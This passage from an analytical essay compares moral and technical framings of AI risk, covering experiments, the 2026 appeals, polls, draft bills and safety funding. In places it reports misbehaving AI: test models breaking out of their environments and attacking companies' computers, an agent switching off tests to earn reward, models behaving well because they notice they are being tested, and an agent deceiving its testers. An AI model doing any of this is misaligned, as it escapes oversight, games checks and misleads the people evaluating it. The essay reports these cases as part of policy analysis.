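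Approving of violence in a survey is very different from committing it, and most people with strong moral convictions never commit it. In 1982, the nuclear freeze movement drew nearly a million people to a peaceful demonstration in New York for a moral cause. Still, the finding gives campaigners who call AI development a crime against humanity a reason to say clearly that they reject violence, and it suggests they should be careful about telling supporters that everyone is on their side.

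### Experiments on AI messages

Much of the argument over how to talk about AI has been about subject matter, especially whether to warn of extinction. Critics say these warnings distract people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim in *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms*. In three experiments with 10,800 participants in total, people read news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, its present effects on society or its benefits.

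Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but not less worried about immediate harms, and people remained much more concerned about immediate harms than about extinction. This is strong evidence against the idea that readers have a fixed amount of worry to divide between the two. It is weaker evidence about politics, because legislatures can hold only so many hearings and foundations have limited budgets, and the experiments did not test how either sets its priorities.

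Extinction warnings may still be a poor way to get people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead. Most of their case rests on earlier psychology research. They say that people avoid thinking about their own death, underestimate exponential growth and have trouble engaging with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. All of this is plausible, but the paper applies these general findings to AI by analogy.

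They also collected new data. In October 2025, 1,063 Americans each answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of 18 messages about AI, and participants picked the most and the least compelling. There were three messages on each of six themes:

| Theme | How its messages did |
|---|---|
| Jobs | Best overall |
| Children | Close behind, and the most consistent |
| Weapons of mass destruction | In the middle |
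| Inequality, mental health | More often picked as least compelling |
| Extinction | Worst overall |

Extinction came last or second to last in most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 put it fourth of the six. This method measures which messages people prefer, so one theme has to come last even if all of them work. The researchers didn't compare people's opinions before and after reading, include a group that read nothing, or record whether anyone signed a petition. Trippenbach and colleagues also report that, in focus groups, people worried about their jobs rarely connected that worry to politics and tended to think retraining was up to them. So a message about jobs may be the most compelling of the 18 and still not get people to write to their representative.

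Their result is compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's. Headlines about extinction can make people more worried about it even if a message about a child's safety moves them more. But neither study compares moral and technical wording. Someone could present job losses as an injustice by employers or as a problem of slow retraining, and extinction as a crime or as a design failure.

The FrameWorks Institute, an American nonprofit that studies how to communicate about social issues, came closer to comparing moral and technical messages. *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) reports three online experiments with 7,867 American adults, run between July 2022 and March 2023. Participants read a short message for at least 30 seconds and then answered questions about bias in AI and how to regulate it. Some messages were explicitly about duty, such as one saying that the government had a responsibility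 to protect the public from harmful AI and was failing to do so. Others appealed to fairness, rights or justice. More technical messages explained that AI is only as good as its training data, or described the people who select data and adjust the programs.

FrameWorks published effects of about 2 to 7 percent for the explanations and metaphors. It gave no figures for the messages about responsibility, fairness, rights or justice, though it recommends appealing to justice. Its researchers compared each message with no message, so they did not test whether moral messages do better than technical ones.

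The best evidence on that question is a pair of messages that both said AI "echoes" the society that produces its data. One described a biased society. The other said that the powerful have much more control than everyone else and that AI echoes their interests. Agreement that biased AI causes harm rose by 1.75 percent after the first message and 6.5 percent after the second. Naming who benefits seems to have helped, although both messages called the harm unintentional. The result is only suggestive, because each message was compared with the control group and not with the other message. FrameWorks also tested a similar pair with the word "amplify" but published figures for only one of the two.

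Researchers at the FrameWorks Institute told participants that AI is a computer process for finding patterns in data and has no awareness or consciousness. In interviews and focus groups, this technical definition seemed to reassure some people who had feared that AI might take over. FrameWorks regards this as an advantage, since it lets advocates move on to bias and justice. For someone worried about losing control of AI, the reassurance is a drawback, and it is misleading, because a system can do harm its makers didn't intend without being conscious. A software agent might switch off tests because training rewarded it for doing so, whether or not it is aware of anything. The definition also poorly describes AI agents that carry out long tasks by themselves, which were not yet in wide use when FrameWorks ran its surveys.

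Technical language can reassure people who ought to be worried, and moral language can make people less willing to compromise when they should. The effect depends on which facts the speaker chooses to present. An accurate technical account of how an AI agent deceived its testers might well alarm people more than an appeal to duty would.

Another AI experiment, by Bingaman and colleagues, compared hopeful and ominous descriptions of AI. It found that pictures of robots or menacing film characters had no effect by themselves but changed the effect of the text. Chan and Kurtis (2026), in *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence*, registered a plan to ask about 1,500 Americans how much better AI would have to perform before they would let it judge court cases or control weapons. Half would read about AI that acts alone and half about AI under human oversight, so the experiment varies the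 system itself and not how it is described. The design can show whether a safeguard wins over people with moral objections, and identify people who refuse at every level of improvement.

None of these studies describes the same AI danger to one group as a wrong that somebody must stop and to another as a fault that engineers can fix, while keeping everything else the same. The hiring experiments by Kodapanakkal and colleagues come closest, but their practical message was about cost. A better test would use the same facts and the same proposed safety measure in both messages, and would include a group that reads neither. Participants would report their support for the measure, their moral conviction and their willingness to accept a weaker version, then report them again a few weeks later.

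Such a test is affordable with members of the public. If the two messages' effects on compromise differed by 0.1 to 0.2, as the hiring experiments suggest, researchers would need 400 to 1,600 people per message. AI researchers' reactions matter most for whether the technical work gets done, but the test would be much harder to run with them because there are far fewer of them and they have less reason to answer surveys for a few dollars.

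## Three public appeals about AI in 2026

Campaigners tried several framings of the danger from AI before 2026. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In its open letter, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, the institute framed the danger partly as a question of who had the right to decide, writing that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". Two months later, the Center for AI Safety published a single sentence calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The sentence contained no accusations or proposals, and the heads of the leading AI companies signed it. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe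 and the public strongly supported it. Engineers could help meet only the first of these conditions, since the second depended on public opinion.

The appeals of 2026 came from a pope, from the staff of AI companies and from a researcher who had just quit one.

| | Encyclical, May | Staff letter, July | Resignation, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker | Pope Leo XIV | More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies | Jacob Coxon of Anthropic, backed by three colleagues |
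| Framing | Moral: AI puts the human person at stake | Mostly engineering: nobody has the tools to slow AI down | Moral: companies are risking everyone's lives |
| Demand | Safeguard the human person | US support for an international effort to build those tools | No particular measure |

### The pope's encyclical

Pope Leo XIV published his first encyclical, a formal papal letter on Catholic teaching, on 25 May 2026. *Magnifica Humanitas* ("magnificent humanity") is about "safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence", which frames the danger as a moral one. This framing is broad enough to cover both a lonely person who talks only to a chatbot and the extinction of humanity. But it gives engineers little to measure, because no failure rate could show that a company had safeguarded the human person.

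Most popes have left the presentation of an encyclical to cardinals, but Leo presented this one himself at the Vatican. The AI experts who attended included Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. One could object that a company selling AI gained respectability by appearing beside the pope. But having an expert at the launch helps answer the charge that the church doesn't understand the subject, which critics made against the American bishops when they wrote about nuclear weapons in 1983. Many of the people best able to give the church technical advice on AI work for AI companies.

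Olah has supported both framings. In 2016 he and other researchers presented AI risk as a set of practical problems, using an office-cleaning robot as the example. Two months after the Vatican launch, he signed the staff letter.

The encyclical had no visible effect on American opinion in its first week. In a poll from 9 to 11 May, 71 percent of Americans said AI was advancing too fast (YouGov, 2026). When YouGov asked a similar question between 29 May and 1 June, 71 percent of Democrats, 66 percent of Republicans and 59 percent of independents said the same, so the overall share can't have risen. But a week is a short time for a long religious text to change opinion, and its main audience is the Catholic Church worldwide.

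### The letter from AI company staff

On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They worried that automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the research needed to build their successors, could speed up progress until nobody understood or controlled the results. According to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they wrote that society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with new risks and strengthen oversight.

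The developers asked the US government to support work with other countries on technical and political tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier". Examples would be a method for auditors to check how much computing power a company uses for training, and a treaty that says who may send the auditors. The developers did not ask anyone to use such tools yet, and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out that they called for neither a stop nor a pause.

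Engineers and executives could sign a request like that without accusing themselves. The list had 1,134 signatories on the first day, according to a copy saved in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026). Willison (2026) found 1,324 a few days later, including Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. OpenAI's chief scientist and its chief research officer also signed, according to Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*. Of the first day's signatories, 267, almost one in four, withheld their names. Some may value their privacy, but with so many anonymous, it seems that many employees thought even a mild letter signed by their own bosses could harm them at work.

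The signatories explained that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but both do worse than if they had cooperated.

Some invented numbers show how this works. Two equal companies can each race or slow down. The chance of a catastrophe is 10 percent if both race, 8 percent if only one does and 2 percent if neither does. A company gains 10 points by getting ahead, 5 by staying level and 1 if it falls behind, and it loses 50 points in a catastrophe. If both race, each can expect $5 - 0.10 \times 50 = 0$ points. The other results for one company are:

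| | The rival slows down | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The company slows down | 4 | −3 |
| The company races | 6 | 0 |

Racing scores higher in both columns, so both companies race and get 0 points, although each could have had 4. Appealing to either company's conscience would mean persuading it to accept −3. If each could check that the other had slowed down, both could have 4, and the signatories were asking governments to build a system of that kind.

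Some legislators quickly took up the idea. On 4 September, those who had led the writing of three state AI safety laws called on the companies to work together. In their letter, published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they wrote that coordinated efforts to pace AI development were "likely the only mechanisms capable of preventing such a catastrophe". They called recent incidents a warning shot. That summer, models that Anthropic and OpenAI were testing had broken out of their test environments and attacked real companies' computers, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers.

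### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. Reports date the post to three different days:

- Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, says Monday, which was 7 September.
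- Fortune (2026) gives 8 September in a later article, and The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* says Tuesday, which is the same day.
- The Turkish site Harici (2026) shows a copy of the post dated 9 September.

Tuesday 8 September is almost certainly right. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), published on Wednesday, says that he resigned on Tuesday and that he and two colleagues went public "last night". It was already Wednesday in Turkey by then, which explains the date on the copy.

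Coxon wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He thought OpenAI's staff hadn't grasped how much was at stake, while Anthropic's staff had but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as careful. He added that executives chose sensible-sounding words for the press but expressed fear in private.

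This is the moral framing in full, with wrongdoers, victims and a broken duty. Coxon's factual claims were more modest. According to The Next Web, he called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure it was under, but not fake. In Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but expected it would have to, because companies under pressure to race "have to cut corners". An engineer could have made the same prediction about incentives without calling anyone irresponsible.

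Coxon's colleagues provided much of the technical content. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". A third safety researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account broadly accurate.

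All three were still at Anthropic when they posted, which made their words harder to dismiss as a grievance. Their support also shows how the two framings can serve different purposes. Coxon's accusation attracted public attention, and Hubinger's admission that there was no plan gave people a specific concern that a regulator could check.

### How many people it reached

Coxon's post had over 115 million views by Wednesday and over 150 million by Thursday. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compared it with earlier resignations. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 had 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 had about 1 million in two days. X counts a view each time a post appears on a screen, so far fewer than 150 million people read Coxon's post, but the gap between it and the earlier posts is still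 very large.

Lichtenberg calls Leike's post nearly identical to Coxon's, which overstates the similarity. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", a complaint about management in which the only obvious victim is the safety team. Sharma wrote that "the world is in peril", a phrase that doesn't identify who put it there. Coxon named two companies and told readers that their own lives were at risk. Feinberg and Willer, or any other researchers who study framing, would expect Coxon's approach to spread better, and research on social media has found that moral and emotional words help posts spread.

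The framing can't take all the credit, because several other things had changed too:

- AI models had recently attacked real companies.
- Senior colleagues backed Coxon within hours.
- Voters had turned against data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI. Lichtenberg cites a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 77 percent worried about electricity rates, and reports that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects in the first quarter of the year.

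He also gives a less flattering explanation, the availability cascade, a term from the economist Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein. In a cascade, a claim seems more plausible each time people meet it, so repetition persuades them in place of evidence. The claim may still be true, but the size of Coxon's audience, 25 times that of Leike's, is no reason to think he is 25 times as likely to be right.

### What the polls show

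A poll taken only after a warning can mislead about its effect, because many Americans already feared AI. In 2025, 77 percent wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, according to Axios' *Americans to business* (2025). A survey for the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for a slowdown, found that just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until someone proved it safe.

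The best comparison comes from a question asked in both March and September 2026. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the September survey, found that 53 percent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. The pollsters described this as little changed from March. The encyclical, the staff letter, the hacking incidents and Coxon's post all came between the two surveys.

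However, the question about daily life is a poor measure of fear of extinction, which could have grown while the answers stayed the same. In September, 73 percent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing worry after a week of warnings.

Coxon's accusation that two companies are gambling with everyone's lives naturally leads to a demand that they stop, but the public's preferred remedy was closer to the staff letter. Ten days after his post, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development rather than stop it, even though most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. When Quinnipiac offered four options on pace, 47 percent chose slowing down and 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing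 powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. In the same survey, 86 percent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if it slowed them down.

The public also saw the danger differently from the researchers. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52 percent were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, while 33 percent were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing harm. Almost three-quarters had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. For those voters, a message about untrustworthy executives may need less explanation than one about misaligned agents.

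### The bill that wasn't there

Politicians reacted much faster than public opinion did. Within about two days, Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who had tried to stop states from regulating AI, called the risk "scary as hell". That week, the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, asked for "cast-iron guarantees" on AI safety, according to Fortune (2026). On 16 September, a coalition that ranged from Consumer Reports to the Institute for Family Studies wrote to the Senate's leaders, citing the summer's incidents and "multiple whistleblower accounts". In the letter, published by the campaign group ARI (2026), the coalition asked for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits.

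Some reports credited Coxon with prompting a new bill. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) described Cruz as co-sponsoring the bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and John Thune, the Republican majority leader. LaCasse (2026) cited unnamed sources who thought the resignation had largely motivated the bill.

The senators had begun before Coxon resigned, and in September they had no agreed bill for anyone to sponsor:

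- On 30 July, Klobuchar said that she and Thune would advance a bill "immediately" after the August recess, as Whitford (2026), in *US AI bill on horizon with Senate leader as cosponsor*, reported.
- On 10 September, two days after Coxon's post, sources told Semafor that the senators might introduce it the following week.
- On 29 September, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that the talks were at a standstill and that no committee would act before the November election. Cruz said there was no bipartisan agreement on the text.

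The post may have sped up the talks by a week or two, but it did not start them. A louder warning also does little to settle what a law should say. According to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D)*, the three senators were close to proposing a bill, but disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. The company wanted a requirement to disclose risks publicly and objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to seek injunctions. Other proposals also predated the post. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) described a House bill from July that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) reported that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal used the alarm to press for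 a vote on their own AI bill. They had introduced one such measure, the U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), almost a year earlier.

The stalled draft combined the two framings. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that the senators were debating a "duty of care". Under the draft, the commerce secretary could ask AI developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. A duty is a moral idea, but a company would have to use evidence such as test results and monitoring records to show that it had met this one. Sweden's road planners accepted a duty of this type and then resisted a law that would have made it binding. The draft also had a drawback for people who wanted strict rules, because it would have overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let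 Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

### A ban and three regulators

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. "Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI..." (Reason, November 2026) described its main provisions. By 4 December, members of Congress had put forward three other major proposals, which "The strongest AI bills yet" (Transformer, December 2026) compared. None of the four is law.

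| Proposal | What it would do |
|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Outlaw superintelligence and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, create a Department of Artificial Intelligence |
| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft) | Put government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for harm to outsiders from a model's unintended actions, let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow |
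| MONITOR Act | Require approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act | Set up evaluations without binding federal safety standards |

The last three would all create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The ban treats superintelligence as something nobody should make, roughly as the 2017 treaty treats nuclear weapons. The other proposals treat an advanced model more like a new drug, which a company may sell unless an evaluation finds it too dangerous.

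Each approach requires someone to answer a hard technical question. Under the ban, lawmakers have to list the traits of a system that doesn't exist yet. If the list is too short, companies will design systems that avoid it, and if it is too long, it will cover ordinary products, which is Reason's complaint. Under the other three, officials have to decide which test results are bad enough to block a model, and the tests have to catch a system that may behave well only because it has noticed it is being tested. Coxon told Axios that models knowing about their tests was "just a daily fact" of working with them.

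The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what the AI companies' staff asked for, since it would let the government limit the speed of AI progress. It also has a Republican backer. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start, a long time for people who fear a catastrophe by the end of the decade. Casar seems to have seen the problem with a broad ban, because in November he prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. Democrats won both houses of Congress that month, but any bill they pass next year will still need President Trump's signature.

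### Four ways to dismiss a warning

**Fearmongering.** Fortune's AI reporter called Coxon's post "another doomsday AI post" that left people anxious and unsure what to do next. The criticism is partly fair, because Coxon made an accusation without giving readers a measure to support, and fear without a remedy often leads people to stop paying attention. But it has no bearing on whether he was right. In answer, Nolan cites a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by AI Impacts, a research group. The typical respondent put the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe outcome from AI at 5 percent, and at 10 percent when the question was about losing control of advanced systems. Researchers have no track record at forecasting extinction, so the figures are weak evidence of the true risk, but they are good evidence that Coxon didn't invent the worry and that AI researchers held it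 before ChatGPT made the subject popular.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made the best-known version of the charge that AI safety serves hidden interests in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He borrowed an economist's phrase, "Baptists and bootleggers". During the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s, Baptists supported the ban because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers supported it because they could sell illegal alcohol at a high price. Andreessen argued that AI safety also has sincere believers, but that the winners will be large AI companies that want regulation to keep out smaller competitors.

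Coxon had an unusually good reply. He left Anthropic after four months, and its employees must stay for six before they own any of their shares. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Axios. He still owned shares in OpenAI, which he had accused of the same recklessness, so a post that wiped out the company's value would have cost him money.

The charge is stronger against the executives who signed the July letter. Anthropic had filed for a stock market listing in June, and a slowdown that applied to everybody might protect the companies already in front. That is a reason to look closely at the rules they propose, but it doesn't make the danger less likely, since bootleggers can profit from a ban on something that really is harmful. The groups that wrote to the Senate on 16 September dealt with this problem sensibly by asking for government standards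 and auditors independent of the companies. Andreessen also has an interest, because his firm invests in AI start-ups that regulation could slow down.

People who speak about moral duty from inside an AI company risk being accused of hypocrisy, since someone who believes that a product has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone should presumably stop making it. Hubinger and Marks were franker than a company's staff usually are, which gave critics evidence for that charge. Cal Newport, a computer scientist and author, turned their admission against their employer in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, whose title treats the statement as a threat rather than a warning.

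The companies usually reply that a less responsible rival would take their place. That reply works in the invented race between two companies because the 50 points a company loses in a catastrophe are only its own loss. If it also counted the harm to everybody else and put the total at 500, slowing down would be the better choice whatever the rival did. Against a racing rival, it would score $1 - 0.08 \times 500 = -39$ by slowing down and $5 - 0.10 \times 500 = -45$ by racing. A company that raced anyway would be putting its own position ahead of other people's lives, as Coxon says.

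But this assumes that the risk falls from 10 to 8 percent when one company slows down alone. Coxon says Anthropic's staff think that they are the most careful and that the world is safer if they get there first. If slowing down let a careless rival win and raised the risk to 12 percent, it would score −59, and the company should race. The charge of hypocrisy therefore depends on how one careful company's withdrawal would change the total risk, and nobody has good evidence on that. The companies have an obvious motive to believe that withdrawing would raise it.

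Some people respond to the moral framing of AI safety with moral claims of their own. In his 2023 *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen wrote that slowing AI down would cost lives, and that deaths AI could have prevented were "a form of murder". Others say that the United States has a duty to stay ahead of China. Coxon thought that people at Anthropic sometimes feared China and OpenAI too much, and that this fear helped to justify pushing ahead.

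Andreessen's claim is serious, since AI may well help to cure diseases, but a rough calculation shows its limits. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, unrealistically, that advanced AI would prevent all of these deaths, so that a one-year delay would lose 60 million lives. With about 8 billion people alive, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves 80 million lives on average. The delay would therefore save more lives than it lost if it cut the risk by more than 0.75 percentage points, and the threshold would be much lower if AI prevented only some deaths.

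Someone who thinks the risk of extinction is one in a million would still reject the delay, and so would someone who thinks a year's delay would make AI no safer. So Andreessen's and Hubinger's estimates of the risk are enough to lead them to opposite conclusions, even if they agree about ethics.

### A danger in the moral views themselves

Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety and organised its 2023 one-sentence statement on extinction, made a different kind of charge the day after Coxon's post. In *Suicidal Compassion* (Hendrycks, 2026), he accuses utilitarians at AI companies of imagining a universe "filled with blissful AIs" and says they might risk human extinction to achieve it. Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that produces the most total well-being, no matter whose it is.

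He worries about reasoning like this. If AI systems could be conscious and happy, they could be far more numerous than people, because copying a program takes fewer resources than raising a child. Their total happiness could then outweigh everything that humans would lose. The calculation about a year's delay counted only the people now alive. Someone who also counted trillions of happy machines as a benefit of building AI could accept a much higher risk to humans, and would regard this as compassion.

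This has force as a criticism of an argument, and it explains why it matters which moral view a company's staff hold as well as how strongly they hold it. It is less convincing as an explanation of what AI companies do. Marks says that they keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of worse competitors, which would be enough to produce the race even if utilitarianism had influenced nobody at the companies. Utilitarians can also be among the most cautious people on this subject. If extinction would prevent all the happiness of future generations, then by utilitarian standards even a small risk of it is very bad, and a delay of a few years matters very little by comparison.

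His essay undermines an assumption behind many appeals to conscience, that an engineer who thinks harder about ethics will become more careful. An employee might think hard and conclude that the machines should inherit the earth. Rules against exposing people to a risk they haven't accepted would guard against that, because they don't let anyone weigh the risk against benefits to others.

### Threats

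In November 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after a reported threat from a former member of Stop AI, a protest group that wants a permanent ban on superintelligence. Stop AI said that he had assaulted another member and renounced nonviolence. The group had expelled him, warned the police that he might be a danger to AI developers, and publicly disowned his actions.

Reporting a fellow campaigner to the police is a much stronger response than issuing a statement in favour of peaceful protest, and it is a sensible model for other groups. One man's behaviour is little evidence of what moral language does to a movement, and opponents who use him to discredit everyone who fears AI are making a weak argument. But a post with 150 million views can easily convince someone that everyone shares his moral view. In the protest experiments, that belief made violence more acceptable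 to people.

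## Which AI safety measures get paid for

The appeals of 2026 produced letters and draft bills, but most of that year's AI safety work depended on grants and government budgets. The reason a funder gives for caring about the danger could affect what its money buys in several ways.

The framing can determine what counts as safety. A fund for keeping AI under human control has no obvious reason to pay for a study of racist hiring software. Similarly, a treaty that defined climate change as human-caused made it hard for poor countries to get money for ordinary flood defences.

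Funders with moral objections can also reject a useful measure because it would help a wrongdoer. Suppose the company with the faulty repair agent asks a foundation to pay for a monitor that catches the agent switching off tests. A foundation that treats the fault as a technical problem would ask how many cases the monitor catches. If it thought the company had no right to sell the agent, it might refuse, since a good monitor would help the company keep selling it.

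Some AI safety demands depend more on campaigning than on research. A donor who wants a ban on superintelligence will pay for organisers, advertisements and lawyers, because experimental results alone cannot persuade a legislature.

### Two institutes change their names

Britain provides the clearest test because its government changed its stated reason for funding AI safety work but kept the same organisation. In November 2023, a Conservative government set up the AI Safety Institute to test advanced AI models. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) listed four priorities for testing: models' ability to help with weapons and cyber-attacks, harm to society, the strength of safeguards, and loss of human control. Harm to society included biased outputs and "systemic discrimination". The institute hired Chris Summerfield, an Oxford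 neuroscientist, to lead its research on harm to society.

Labour won the 2024 election, and on 14 February 2025 its technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* (2025) stated that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" and quoted Kyle as saying that its work "won't change".

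| | AI Safety Institute | AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | "Minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from advances in AI | Protect national security and protect citizens from crime |
| Weapons and cyber-attacks | Included | Included, with a new team on criminal misuse |
| Loss of control | Included | Included |
| Bias and discrimination | Included | Left to other parts of the department |
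| Persuasion and manipulation | Included | Still studied |
| Money | £100 million to start, with a promise to keep funding at the 2024–25 level until 2030 if still needed | £66 million in 2025–26, then £60 million a year until 2029–30, plus £120 million announced in October 2026 |

In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that his department was handling the work on bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways to reduce discrimination by AI, and through its work on checking that organisations use AI responsibly. He gave no figures for either, so it is unclear from the letter whether bias research lost money or only moved. He also kept the subject that worries many AI safety researchers most, warning that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them.

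Kyle told Parliament that the new name reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on". The 2023 plan contradicts him on bias, but the change was narrower than the new name suggests. In May 2026 the AI Security Institute was publishing tests of models' hacking abilities and work on whether people will be able to keep overseeing AI systems. Its website later featured a large study, published in *Science*, of how AI models persuade people. Persuasion had been part of the old institute's work on harm to society, so the government dropped bias but kept other topics from the same category.

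Outside experts objected to the change for different reasons. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quoted Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of technology. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) criticised the new partnership with the defence ministry's science laboratory, arguing that AI systems used in national security carry serious risks of their own.

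The Labour MP Anneliese Dodds later complained, in a debate recorded in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, that the institute's tests had not prevented the chatbot Grok from producing over 3 million sexualised images. The failure was serious, but a broader mandate probably wouldn't have prevented it. The institute has never been a regulator and had no power to block a model under either name. To stop the images, the government would have needed a law allowing someone to block the model's release.

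The American change went further. On 3 June 2025, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) described the old office as one that defined the risks of AI and gave guidance on reducing them. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), the new center's tasks included making voluntary agreements with AI companies, testing foreign models for hidden back doors, and opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad.

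Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also wanted the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cyber-attacks and chemical weapons. That wording matters to anyone worried about superintelligence, because nobody can demonstrate its dangers before it exists. The biologists who called for a pause on some recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 could point only to a potential risk, so a funder applying Lutnick's rule might have told them to continue.

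Carvao (2025), in *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics*, described a shift in priorities from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and global competitiveness. He is right about the shift, but it came after voters had elected a new government. Donald Trump would probably have directed the institute towards competition with China whatever it was called.

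In both countries, the focus on security also changed who was blamed. Safety researchers look for faults in what AI companies make, while security researchers look mainly for criminals and hostile states who might use it. Companies can support security work without accepting that they did anything wrong.

### Why Britain added £120 million

Renaming the British institute had little visible effect on its regular budget. *DSIT Research and Development (R&D) plans to 2029/2030* (2025) described the institute's £60 million a year as enough to "maintain current operations".

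The large increase came 20 months after the renaming. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) put the extra £120 million in a security package that also included £165 million for protection against biological threats and £130 million for cyber defence. The Treasury justified the package by arguing that Britain would gain the economic benefits of AI only if its infrastructure and businesses could withstand such threats. The announcement also offered £10 million a year to study how AI will change jobs.

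Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* linked the money to that summer's hacking incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. The incidents explain the timing much better than the institute's new name does. Still, having "security" in its name made the institute easy to include in a security package, and it might have had to argue harder for the money if it had still been studying discrimination.

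### The private funders and their reasons

Private donors now spend far more on AI safety than the British government does. The largest that publishes its figures is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025. It changed its name because it had begun to direct money from many donors, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*.

Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gave its spending on AI safety research, security and training as $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million. The table compares it with three other funders:

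- The Alignment Project, which the British institute runs with money from governments, charities and AI companies. AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* sets out its aims and grants.
- The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI and describes its community grants in *Supporting Communities* (2026).
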